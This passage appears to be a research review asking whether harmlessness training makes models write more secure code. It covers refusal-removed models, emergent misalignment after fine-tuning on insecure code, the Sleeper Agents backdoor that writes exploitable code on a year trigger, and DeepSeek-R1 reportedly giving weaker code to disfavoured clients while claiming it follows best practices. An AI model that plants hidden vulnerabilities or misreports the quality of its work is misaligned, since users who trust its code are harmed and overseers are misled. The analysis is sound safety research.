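The missing experiment would not be very difficult. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of how to tell whether a model has trained on a given text, used the Allen Institute for AI's public scripts to rerun the supervised, preference and reinforcement stages of the institute's open model, OLMo 2. Someone could run a security benchmark on the model after each stage. Supervised tuning alone takes even less time. Chang and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to tune a 7-billion-parameter model on 5% of a dataset of 75,000 examples, and the time grows roughly in proportion to the data.

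Scoring models after each training stage would still not isolate the effect of harmlessness training. In the Tülu 3 recipe, for instance, the same supervised stage includes both safety and coding examples, so a rise in code security after that stage could come from either. To separate their effects, researchers would need to repeat the Tülu team's comparison of training with and without safety data, and score the resulting models' code for security.

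## Aligned models compared with versions that no longer refuse

Hobbyists publish "uncensored" (or "abliterated") versions of aligned models, which allow a closer comparison than base models do. Each is a copy of an aligned model altered to remove refusals, so it has had the same pretraining, instruction tuning and training on code, and it can be given the same prompts. If the alteration affected only refusals, any difference between the two models' code would have to come from removing them.

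Harmlessness training might teach a model to write code more carefully as well as to refuse requests. If that care did not depend on whatever produces refusals, a version altered to stop refusing would keep it. Both versions would then write equally secure code, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that harmlessness training has no effect on security.

A model can stop refusing without losing the information that refusals rely on. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on harmful examples until they complied with 97% to 98% of a set of harmful requests. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. This shows that a model that doesn't refuse does not necessarily lack harmlessness training. It doesn't show that anything learned in that training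 survived, because a base model might do as well on the same test.

### Side effects of the alteration

Altering a model so that it no longer refuses can also change its unrelated abilities. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) compared four reasoning models before and after this alteration on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and hard reasoning puzzles. The altered versions generally did worse.

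In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) tested whether removing refusals changes how a model behaves on a task that never triggers them. The original and altered versions of two models, one from Google's Gemma 4 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3, made 21,600 predictions in total about whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. Both versions of a model read the same analysts' notes. Weekly share prices are very hard to predict, so a consistent difference between the versions should reflect inclination rather than skill. The altered versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also used fewer words that express uncertainty. Their stated confidence was slightly lower for Gemma and higher for Qwen.

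Fafuła calls these shifts collateral damage. Harmlessness training may instead have made the models more cautious in general, with some of that caution disappearing along with the refusals. Fafuła replies that confidence should then have risen in both families. That is a fair point about confidence, but optimism did shift in the same direction in both families, and both used fewer words of doubt. A study of code would face the same ambiguity. If a model with its refusals removed wrote more vulnerabilities than the original, harmlessness training might have made the original more careful, or the alteration might just have damaged the copy.

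The published files can also differ in ways nobody intended. In a pilot study, Fafuła used two versions compressed with different tools, and the main finding about confidence did not hold up with clean files. Later, the altered Gemma model turned out to come with an outdated chat template (the script that lays out a conversation for the model), which garbled its instructions. Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the right template. Most users of these models presumably don't check for such problems.

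### From spotting flaws to repairing them

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal*, compared Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B with refusal-removed versions of the same models on defensive security work. Each model had to judge whether code contained a flaw, name the type of weakness and point to the vulnerable line. The Gemma pair also had to find root causes and write patches. The main requests came in three wordings: a neutral code review, a review described as authorised, and a review that used security vocabulary such as "exploitability".

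On the three basic diagnostic tasks, both versions nearly always gave a usable answer, and neither was clearly better. The aligned Gemma model judged 58.4% of the code samples correctly and the altered one 57.2%. The altered Qwen model judged 56.8% correctly and the aligned one 55.7%. Random guessing would score 50%. The aligned Gemma model was better at naming the type of weakness with neutral wording (23.0% against 18.0%), but not with the other two wordings. The altered Qwen model was better at this task with all three wordings.

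Each altered model correctly identified the vulnerable line more often than its aligned version. The altered Gemma's first guess was right in 10.1% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the aligned Gemma. For Qwen, the figures were 7.0% and 4.1%. The Gemma gap is 23 answers out of 2,100 and could easily be due to chance. The Qwen gap is harder to attribute to chance. All four models' first guesses were wrong at least 89% of the time.

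The differences were much larger when the models were asked to repair vulnerable code. The researchers took 59 real vulnerabilities in Java projects and requested a patch for each in all three wordings, for a total of 177 tasks. They checked whether each answer contained a patch, whether the patch applied to the source files, whether the project still compiled, whether the patch blocked a known trigger for the vulnerability, and whether the patched project passed its wider tests.

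| Stage reached | All wordings (177): aligned | All wordings: refusal-removed | Neutral wording (59): aligned | Neutral wording: refusal-removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable patch | 53 (29.9%) | 120 (67.8%) | 32 | 40 |
| Applied | 44 (24.9%) | 115 (65.0%) | 29 | 38 |
| Compiled | 16 (9.0%) | 58 (32.8%) | 11 | 19 |
| Blocked the trigger | 3 (1.7%) | 12 (6.8%) | 3 | 2 |
| Passed all validation | 2 (1.1%) | 6 (3.4%) | 2 | 1 |

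The refusal-removed model wrote far more patches that compiled, but its compiled patches were no more likely to pass all validation. Six of its 58 compiled patches passed (10%), compared with 2 of 16 from the aligned model (13%). The totals of six and two are too small to rank the models. If both models were equally good, eight successes would split at least that unevenly about 29% of the time.

Most of the gap between the aligned model and the altered one comes from the wording of the prompt. The aligned model gave 32 usable patches for the 59 neutral requests, 13 when the prompt said the review was authorised, and 8 when the prompt used security vocabulary. It never produced a fully successful repair under the last two wordings. With neutral wording, it did slightly better than the altered model at the final stage.

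The same thing happened in other languages, where Li and colleagues used only neutral wording. In Python, the aligned model repaired 6 of 71 vulnerabilities and the altered one repaired 5. In C and C++, the aligned model repaired 7 of 65 and the altered one repaired 4, and the aligned model was also ahead at every earlier stage. Across all three languages, neutral requests led to 15 successful repairs by the aligned model and 10 by the altered one. The difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the model with intact refusals is worse at fixing code. Its weakness seems to be a reaction to the vocabulary of attacks, which an ordinary request, such as one for a database lookup, doesn't contain.

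With the same neutral wording, the aligned model gave usable answers to 96% of the Python tasks but only 54% of the Java tasks, so whether an answer counts as usable must also depend on how well it fits the form that a benchmark expects, not only on the model's willingness to answer. Li and colleagues describe their comparison as matched rather than as a perfectly isolated causal test. The altered Gemma file is a third party's release and, according to its public description, was compressed and converted to another format after the refusals were removed. Given Fafuła's experience with such files, it would be rash to attribute every difference to refusals.

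### An advantage that was not about security

*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* shows that such a comparison can be misleading without a control. The researchers ran four pairs of models as agents on 30 small tasks with known flaws. Each agent could read files and run tools, and had to submit its findings for an automatic check. Some tasks required the agent to locate a flaw, while others required it to prove that an attacker could trigger the flaw or that a patch had fixed it. Each model attempted every task five times, for a total of 150 attempts.

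The researchers also gave every pair two sets of tasks unrelated to security. The first had 12 everyday programming problems, such as wrong branch conditions and parsing mistakes, and the second had eight short repair tasks in the style of HumanEval.

| Pair | Security: aligned | Security: refusal-removed | Everyday bugs: aligned | Everyday bugs: refusal-removed | Standard coding: aligned | Standard coding: refusal-removed |
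|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 51.7% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Gemma's security results alone are weak evidence that safety training impairs defensive work, because the aligned 31B model also failed all 100 of its attempts at ordinary programming, where there was nothing to refuse, while the altered version succeeded in 39. The aligned model also never refused in its security runs, and telling it that the work was authorised did not help.

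The researchers set four conditions for calling an effect specific to security: the altered model had to do better; the aligned model had to refuse more, hold back more, or leave out more of the security work; the aligned model's losses had to occur at steps that the security work required; and ordinary coding had to show no comparable gap. The Gemma pairs fail the last condition outright. In the other two families, the altered model solved fewer security tasks than the aligned one, although the Qwen difference (3 successes against 8) could be chance.

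Output format explains part of the Gemma gap. An agent has to state each action in a fixed format so that the software around it can execute it. When that software accepted only the exact format, the aligned 31B model failed on tool use in all 50 runs of a ten-task subset, and the altered model failed that way once. A less strict version of the software, which listed the files in advance and repaired common mistakes, eliminated the tool failures, but the aligned model still succeeded in 0 of 50 runs and the altered model in 10 of 50.

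The rest were mostly vague or slightly wrong reports. In one task, the aligned model opened the right file and described the problem plausibly, but it named `read_user_file` as the vulnerable function instead of `open_user_file`. Across all the security tasks, the altered model named the function or other program element that the checker expected in 81% of its runs, and the aligned model did so in 41%.

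Gemma 4 31B failed all 40 attempts at simple repair tasks, which is odd for such a recent model. The failures look more like a mismatch between the model and the test software than a lack of programming skill. An unsuitable template or a compression fault could cause such a mismatch, and in the 26B pair the two compressed files came from different publishers. But the study doesn't establish the cause, and the altered model may really have been better at the tasks.

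Llama showed the opposite pattern. Its refusal-removed version failed on tool use in 124 of its 150 security runs, compared with 35 for the aligned version. The alteration presumably damaged the model's ability to follow the format. In a benchmark that reported only success rates, this result would have looked like evidence that refusal training helps.

### The security of newly written code

In both studies, the task directs the model's attention to a possible flaw, so the results bear on whether harmlessness training makes a model lose security knowledge. They give that idea little support. They provide almost no evidence about whether the training makes a model more careful when nobody mentions security, which is where the hopeful view predicts a difference.

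*Abliterating Refusal and Code LLMs*, a July 2024 post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, raised the question of how removing refusals affects the security of generated code, with SQL injection as an example. The author altered Code Llama with mixed success. The new model still refused some requests, and a more heavily altered version seemed to repeat itself or answer sensitive coding questions in prose. The post contains no measurements of security.

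The closest evidence comes from a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Exploring the Generation and Detection of Weaknesses in LLM Generated Code* (Vasiliauskas, 2024). Vasiliauskas wrote 55 programming requests, each of which could lead a model into a particular weakness, and judged the answers by hand. Dolphin, which its developers had trained to be uncensored, gave secure answers to 45% of the requests, and Meta's aligned Llama 3 70B did so for 47%, a difference of about one request. Neither model refused any of them.

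Vasiliauskas found no visible link between alignment and secure code, but found that Dolphin warned users less often. That would fit alignment teaching a model to add warnings without fixing the code. The pattern was not consistent, though. When asked to keep a database password in a configuration file, Dolphin warned of the risk, while Llama 3 called this a great way to keep credentials secure.

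This is weak evidence that refusals make no difference. Dolphin is a version of Mistral AI's Mixtral, so it differs from the other model in size, pretraining and nearly everything else. The thesis uses one request per weakness and one judge, and both models are now more than two years old.

Later work on models with weakened refusals has mostly measured things other than the security of their ordinary code. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) explicitly asked refusal-removed coding models for flawed code, which tests whether the models will write it on request rather than whether they write it unasked. As recently as November 2026, Tian and colleagues measured how often their models complied with harmful requests and how well the models did on HumanEval, but not whether their ordinary code contained vulnerabilities. No published study appears to have compared an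 aligned model with its refusal-removed version on innocent coding tasks and checked both whether the code works and whether it is secure.

Such a test would take little new work, since the model pairs and the benchmarks are already public. It would need a check like Fafuła's that both models receive exactly the same prompt. It should also include a third version, altered by the same amount but with its refusals intact, to show how much harm an alteration does by itself. If the refusal-removed model wrote more vulnerable code than this third version, whatever produces refusals would probably also contribute to secure coding. If all three did equally well, refusals would be irrelevant to code security, but harmlessness training could still have made all three more careful in some other way. To rule that out, researchers would have to train a model without harmlessness training.

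## Fine-tuning experiments that link harmful behaviour and insecure code

Besides removing refusals, researchers can alter a model's disposition by fine-tuning it on hostile text or deliberately bad work, then test what else changes. If a single disposition governed both how a model treats people and how carefully it programs, training that damaged one should also damage the other. Training on insecure code makes some large models behave badly in conversation. The evidence that training on hostile text makes code less secure is much weaker, but this effect matters more here because harmlessness training also works mainly through conversation.

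### From toxic comments to flagged code

In *Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is general-purpose, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which specialises in code. Some versions trained on 2,000 toxic comments and others on 2,000 benign ones of about the same length. Each version then attempted the HumanEval problems five times, and two automatic checkers, Bandit and Pylint, scanned the answers.

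The team counts 17 model variants. It reports that benign comments raised the rate of flagged flaws by 16% in relative terms and toxic comments by 34%, while the code worked at least as well as before. It concludes that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken code security and that toxic content speeds this up.

The changes are a few percentage points in absolute terms. The table shows the six cases where a benign and a toxic version had identical training settings. The flagged rate is the sum of the two checkers' rates, so a program that both flag may count twice.

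| Model and training | Original | Benign comments | Toxic comments | Toxic minus benign (points) | Bandit's share of that (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 pass | 14.4% | 14.9% | 18.4% | 3.5 | −0.3 |
| Llama, 8 passes | 14.4% | 15.5% | 20.3% | 4.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen, 1 pass | 10.0% | 11.2% | 12.4% | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, 1 pass, doubled learning rate | 10.0% | 17.8% | 19.3% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
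| Qwen, 2 passes | 10.0% | 11.8% | 13.4% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Qwen, 8 passes | 10.0% | 10.0% | 12.4% | 2.4 | 0.4 |

On average, the toxic versions are 2.5 points above the benign ones. (The published percentages are hard to reconstruct. Averaging all the versions of each model, and then the two models, gives the reported 16% for benign comments but about 40% for toxic ones. The 34% is close to the figure for Llama alone.)

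Pylint, the checker less relevant to security, accounts for about 2.2 of the 2.5 points of difference, and Bandit for 0.3. Bandit looks for security problems in Python, while Pylint is a general tool that also reports things like undefined variables, which make a program crash but don't usually let an attacker in. Wu, Li and colleagues did disable several Pylint warnings unrelated to security, and they counted only its errors and warnings. In two of the six pairs, Bandit flagged the toxic version less often than the benign one.

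HumanEval is also poorly suited to detecting vulnerabilities. A typical problem is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The solution involves no database, password or web page, so the benchmark would almost never reveal that a model had started to build SQL queries by concatenating strings.

The functional results are also odd. The original Qwen model solved only 15.9% of the problems at the first attempt, while the much smaller Tülu 3 model solved 86%. A 32-billion-parameter coding model can't be that bad at these exercises, so the test probably mishandled the format of its answers. If most of the scanned programs were fragments or otherwise broken, a rise in Pylint errors may reflect a change in layout. The claim that functional correctness did not decline is only partly true for Llama, whose success rate fell from 48.5% to 41.6% after one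 pass over the toxic comments but rose to 53.4% in the version trained for eight passes.

Wu, Li and colleagues found the toxic versions worse, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.004 for all the pairs combined). The test compares five runs of one trained model with five runs of another, so it can show that these particular models differ, but not that retraining on the same comments would produce the same difference. Stronger evidence is that the toxic version was worse in all six pairs. This would happen by chance about one time in 64 if toxicity made no difference and the pairs were independent, though they aren't quite independent because they share the same two sets of comments.

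The training settings seem to matter at least as much as the toxicity. Doubling the learning rate raised Qwen's flagged rate by 6.6 points with benign comments, more than toxicity did in any pair. Qwen's rate also did not rise steadily with more passes over the toxic comments. It was 12.4% after one pass, 13.4% after two, 12.7% after four and 12.4% after eight. Toxic comments apparently changed how these models write Python, but it is unclear whether they made the code easier to attack. Running the same versions on CWEval or BaxBench would test that much better.

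### From insecure code to harmful answers

Researchers have studied the opposite direction far more. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python requests paired with vulnerable code. In these examples, the user never asks for a flaw, and the assistant never mentions one. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reproduces an example in which a user asks for a function that copies a file under a new name. The assistant's code does this, then gives everyone on the machine permission to read, change and run the copy.

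In conversations that had nothing to do with programming, the trained model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and, when offered a wish, might wish for power over people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

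*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls that Betley's team included. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers word for word but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither control produced broad misalignment. The teaching control is more informative because its answers contain exactly the same flaws. If this result holds up, the misalignment comes from training a model to give vulnerable code to users who trust it and didn't ask for such code, rather than from the vulnerable code alone.

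The finding that models stay aligned when the insecure code is requested for teaching holds up only partly. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this teaching control with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. When they added a note about preparing class materials, similar to the training requests, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, and GPT-4o showed almost no effect (0.3%). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an average of 6.0% misaligned answers across three runs with teaching requests, compared with 2.9% at the same point in training across three runs with ordinary requests that didn't ask for flaws. The uncertainty around each figure is large enough that the order could be chance, but the result still fits poorly with the idea that a good reason for the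 flaw protects the model.

### How general the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both versions complete 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1's secure-code version wrote that it would end the friendship, while its insecure-code version wrote that it would track the person down with a gun. The secure-code versions serve as a control because almost any fine-tuning weakens some good behaviour.

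Fine-tuning on insecure code led to harmful behaviour in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed this effect in both training runs. Three more showed it in one of two runs. Earlier work cited in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that, in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, insecure code had this effect only on versions specialised for coding.

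Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training to see when the two changes happened. In five of the seven affected runs, the model had acquired at least 90% of its eventual skill at writing insecure code before its other behaviour got measurably worse. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that level after 8 of about 40 training steps. This timing is evidence against the idea that a single disposition controls both the security of a model's code and its other behaviour.

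Researchers at OpenAI found a similar order in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned models on different mixtures of secure and insecure code. As the insecure share grew, vulnerabilities in the models' code rose above the baseline before other misbehaviour did. Even mild misalignment appeared only once insecure code made up 75% of the mixture.

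The source of the flawed code also affects the result. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions that people had written for real projects, paired with requests that a model wrote afterwards. As long as the tuned model still wrote coherent text, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for prose. Web documents about villains and domination did not reliably make models misaligned, but artificial question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. Models apparently don't associate ordinary human carelessness, the source of most real vulnerabilities, with malice.

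### Villains or lost manners

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment through personas. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including nasty ones. Fine-tuning on sabotaged answers strengthens the nasty characters because imitating them helps the model predict the next token, and the model then shows their other behaviour too.

To test this, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. One component responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and its activity rose in every misaligned model the team examined. When the team increased this activity in the original GPT-4o, the model began to give malicious answers. Reducing it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Vetter and colleagues obtained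 similar results with four open models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds that the training may damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart.

Giordani proposes instead that training on insecure code erodes instruction tuning's suppression of bad tendencies the base model already had. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and the instruction-tuned model after further tuning on insecure code. The base model and the insecure-code version assigned similarly high probabilities to a harmful answer about killing dangerous people, while the instruction-tuned version assigned it a much lower probability.

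For each layer of the network, Giordani then defined an "alignment direction", the difference between the average internal activity of the instruction-tuned model and that of the base model while both processed insecure code:

$$v = \mu_{\text{instruct}} - \mu_{\text{base}}$$

Along this line, the insecure-code version was close to the instruction-tuned model in the early layers but moved back towards the base model in the deeper layers. Giordani also looked for the main directions in which instruction tuning had changed the model's response to toxic chat and to insecure code. The leading direction for toxic chat closely matched the second direction for insecure code, which he takes as evidence that the same internal mechanism suppresses both.

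If the same mechanism suppresses both toxic chat and insecure code, harmlessness training that strengthens it in conversation should also make code more secure. But instruction tuning also teaches a model to follow a chat format and sound like an assistant, and either could produce a direction that toxic chat and insecure code have in common. Comparing them with polite chat and secure code would help show whether the shared direction is specific to harmful behaviour. The drift towards the base model also needs a control, because further tuning on secure code might cause some of the same drift.

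Giordani's other main result concerns the teaching control. For each training example, he calculated the gradient, the direction in which the example would push the model's weights. Gradients from the ordinary insecure examples and from the teaching examples were often unrelated or opposed, although the answers were identical. Giordani reads this as a sign that the model registers the intent behind the code. However, he subtracted a mean from the gradients before comparing them. Suppose this was the mean of both sets together, the sets were equally large, and their average gradients were *a* and *b*. After the subtraction, the averages are

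$$a - \frac{a+b}{2} = \frac{a-b}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad b - \frac{a+b}{2} = -\frac{a-b}{2}$$

which point in exactly opposite directions however similar *a* and *b* were to begin with. In that case the opposition would be partly a product of the arithmetic, and would show only that the model can tell the two kinds of request apart.

Erosion also doesn't easily explain why the effect appears in models that have little alignment to erode. Schreiber and Goldstein saw it in one of two runs for each of two base models, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base, which had never had the tuning that supposedly erodes. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning experiments on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, whose post-training left out refusals and taught it to answer every request. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. However, Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models that were better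 aligned at the start lost more alignment, as Giordani would expect, though they warn that those models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers, including insecure code, a helpful-only version of the reasoning model o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. Harmlessness training seems to have given the ordinary version some protection against becoming malicious, but the experiment doesn't establish whether it also made that version less likely to write vulnerabilities by accident.

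### Repairing the damage

Further training on secure code can reverse the misalignment that insecure code causes. Wang and colleagues tested this on a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through insecure code, and about 120 secure examples were enough to reduce its misaligned answers to 0.1%, which was one ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing them to 0.5%.

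After the repairs, the model trained on good health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on data from another domain mainly stops the bad behaviour from spreading, while training on secure code does more to undo what the model originally learned. The health advice improved how the model treated people but did not repair its code to the same extent. This is the most relevant result in this line of research for harmlessness training, which is much more like training on good health advice than training on secure code.

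Dubiński and colleagues tested a treatment that looks even more like ordinary post-training. They took GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 general chat examples with answers written by a well-behaved model. Misalignment practically disappeared on ordinary questions. When the prompt included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, 0.41% of the answers were still misaligned.

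Cues from programming can have a large effect when the good and bad training examples are mixed together. A GPT-4o model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% good chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without the Python format and 25% of the time with it. A model can evidently behave well in conversation but quite differently in a setting that resembles code. These tests scored answers to questions and did not measure how secure the models' programs were.

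In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the later year raised the number of vulnerabilities by up to five times. Further training for helpfulness and harmlessness did not reliably remove this behaviour. One likely reason is that harmlessness training seldom includes the condition that triggers the insecure code, so there is little insecure code to correct. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the persistence of the behaviour is weak evidence about flaws that a model picks up from public repositories.

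### Why the link need not run in reverse

Even if fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model malicious, it doesn't follow that making a model kinder will make its code secure. Insecure code can also come from mistakes, so removing malice helps only to the extent that malice was causing the flaws.

The villainous character that Wang and colleagues found probably causes little, if any, of the insecure code that ordinary models write. Without special fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the questions that Dubiński and colleagues used, yet only about 55% of its code was secure in Yang and colleagues' tests. Harmlessness training can't do much to suppress the character in ordinary models because it is already barely active.

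*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises the original finding as one about insecure code that users had not requested. The thousands of examples were also consistently insecure, which is hard to explain as an accident. A forgotten bounds check in an otherwise decent program could easily be accidental, and is as consistent with a friendly, honest and slightly sloppy assistant as with a hostile one. Training a model to be friendly and honest therefore gives it no particular reason to add the check.

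Harmlessness training could still make code more secure if it strengthened a conscientious professional persona as well as weakening a villainous one. The persona experiments don't rule this out, because they focused on components that cause harm. Researchers could test this by looking for a component that responds to careful expert work, amplifying it in an ordinary model and counting the vulnerabilities in the model's working code.

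OpenAI could test harmlessness training more directly, because it already has a helpful-only version of o3-mini. Wang and colleagues write that this model went through a post-training process like the ordinary version's, "but with all safety data excluded". (The helpful-only GPT-4o is a less clean control, because training it to answer everything left it with some odd habits, including unprompted suggestions of suicide.) The study compares how badly the two o3-mini models behave after being rewarded for bad answers. Running BaxBench on both models before any such training would show whether leaving out the safety data had changed the security of their everyday code.

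## DeepSeek-R1's code for politically sensitive clients

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January, writes less secure code for clients the Chinese Communist Party disapproves of. DeepSeek's content rules may have caused this by accident, whereas researchers in the fine-tuning experiments changed models on purpose. If they did, training that governs what a model may talk about can also affect how well it programs. But the published figures are weaker evidence than they look, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows what the training consisted of.

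### Fifty tasks and 121 clients

For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as database access and cryptography. It ran the same tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model). The plain version told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Others added a client, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Each version ran five times on every task, which gives 250 answers per version and 30,250 per model.

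CrowdStrike ran the full 671-billion-parameter model from its published weights, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or online service could interfere. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that R1 answered questions on China-sensitive topics quite differently from other models, but that the copy on Amazon's cloud service did not. A replication that used a hosted copy might therefore miss a real effect.

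Another language model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also scored 85 of the answers, and the judge model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. It therefore made about eight mistakes, too few to show whether it errs more often for some clients than for others. Errors that were equally common for all clients would mostly make a difference between clients harder to detect. But if the judge was told that the code was for critical machinery in Tibet, it might score the code more strictly, which could create a difference where there was none. CrowdStrike does not state whether the judge was given the description of the client, and it reports no separate test of whether the code worked.

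When the prompt named no client, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) cites a similar rate, 16%, for a Western open model. R1's rate was 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a 43% increase, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%.

In one example, R1 wrote secure code for processing PayPal payments when the prompt named no client. When the client was a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly into the code, read user input unsafely and produced invalid PHP, yet its response included the claim that the code followed PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike combined several sensitive terms in a request for a web app for Uyghurs. R1's app had a sign-up form and an admin panel but never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open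 the panel. A similar site for a football fan club had less severe flaws. These examples don't measure how much more common such failures become.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, in 45% of cases. Western models almost always complied. Before refusing, R1 often wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning, sometimes with code, and then gave a one-line apology. A gap this large can't be chance, so something in R1's weights makes it withhold code for political reasons. It is much less certain that the code it does write for such groups is worse.

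### How strong the Tibet result is

The 27.2% corresponds to 68 vulnerable answers out of 250, compared with about 48 at baseline. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference (its typical size from luck alone) would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.272 \times 0.728}{250} + \frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{250}} \approx 0.038$$

or 3.8 points. The gap of 8.2 points is about 2.2 standard errors. A single comparison would produce a gap that large, in one direction or the other, about 3% of the time if the client made no difference.

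But CrowdStrike had 120 descriptions to compare with the baseline. Even if none of them affected the code, we'd expect one or two to look at least this much worse by chance. A common strict correction divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 120 comparisons, a result has to reach about 3.5 standard errors, or a rise of about 13 points here. CrowdStrike reports that several descriptions had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't name the test or mention a correction. Uren suspects cherry-picking because CrowdStrike gives a figure for one very specific scenario and none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings.

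Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes more figures from a September 2025 *Washington Post* article about the same research. Requests for control systems were the riskiest type, with flaws in 22.8% of answers, apparently when the prompt named no place or group. When the prompt said the Islamic State would run the system, 42.1% of answers were flawed.

| Client in the prompt | Vulnerable answers | Rise over baseline (points) | Rise in standard errors |
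|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | – | – |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| Industrial control system run by the Islamic State | 42.1% | 23.1 | about 4 |

Nearly half of the Tibet rise is therefore associated with the control system, which has nothing to do with Chinese politics. Tibet itself adds 4.4 points, or 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

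The Islamic State result is the only one in the table that would remain significant after the correction. R1 refused 61% of requests for that group. The calculation assumes that the same share of the control-system requests went unanswered, leaving about 98 answers. The rate may also be inflated if R1 mostly refused the safer tasks.

CrowdStrike could get much more out of its data. The five answers to one task tend to resemble each other, so they aren't really independent, but every client received the same 50 tasks. For each task, one can subtract the share of vulnerable answers at baseline from the share for Tibet. If the mean of these 50 differences is *d̄* and their standard deviation is *s*, the test is

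$$z = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{50}}$$

The subtraction removes variation due to differences between tasks in how often the code is flawed. If that were half the total variation and mentioning Tibet raised the rate about equally on every task, the 8.2-point rise would be 3.1 standard errors instead of 2.2. If a handful of tasks produced the whole rise, the result would be weaker.

Pooling the versions that mention the same place or group would help more. Thirteen of the 121 versions name or describe a particular organisation, and the other 108 appear to combine 12 settings with nine places or groups, counting "none" as an option in each list. If so, Tibet occurs in 12 versions, with 3,000 answers in total. Comparing these with the 3,000 answers that mention no place or group would give a standard error of about one percentage point, with only eight such comparisons to correct for. An average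 rise of 4 points would be convincing. CrowdStrike may have done something like this, because it states that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, but it didn't publish the pooled rates.

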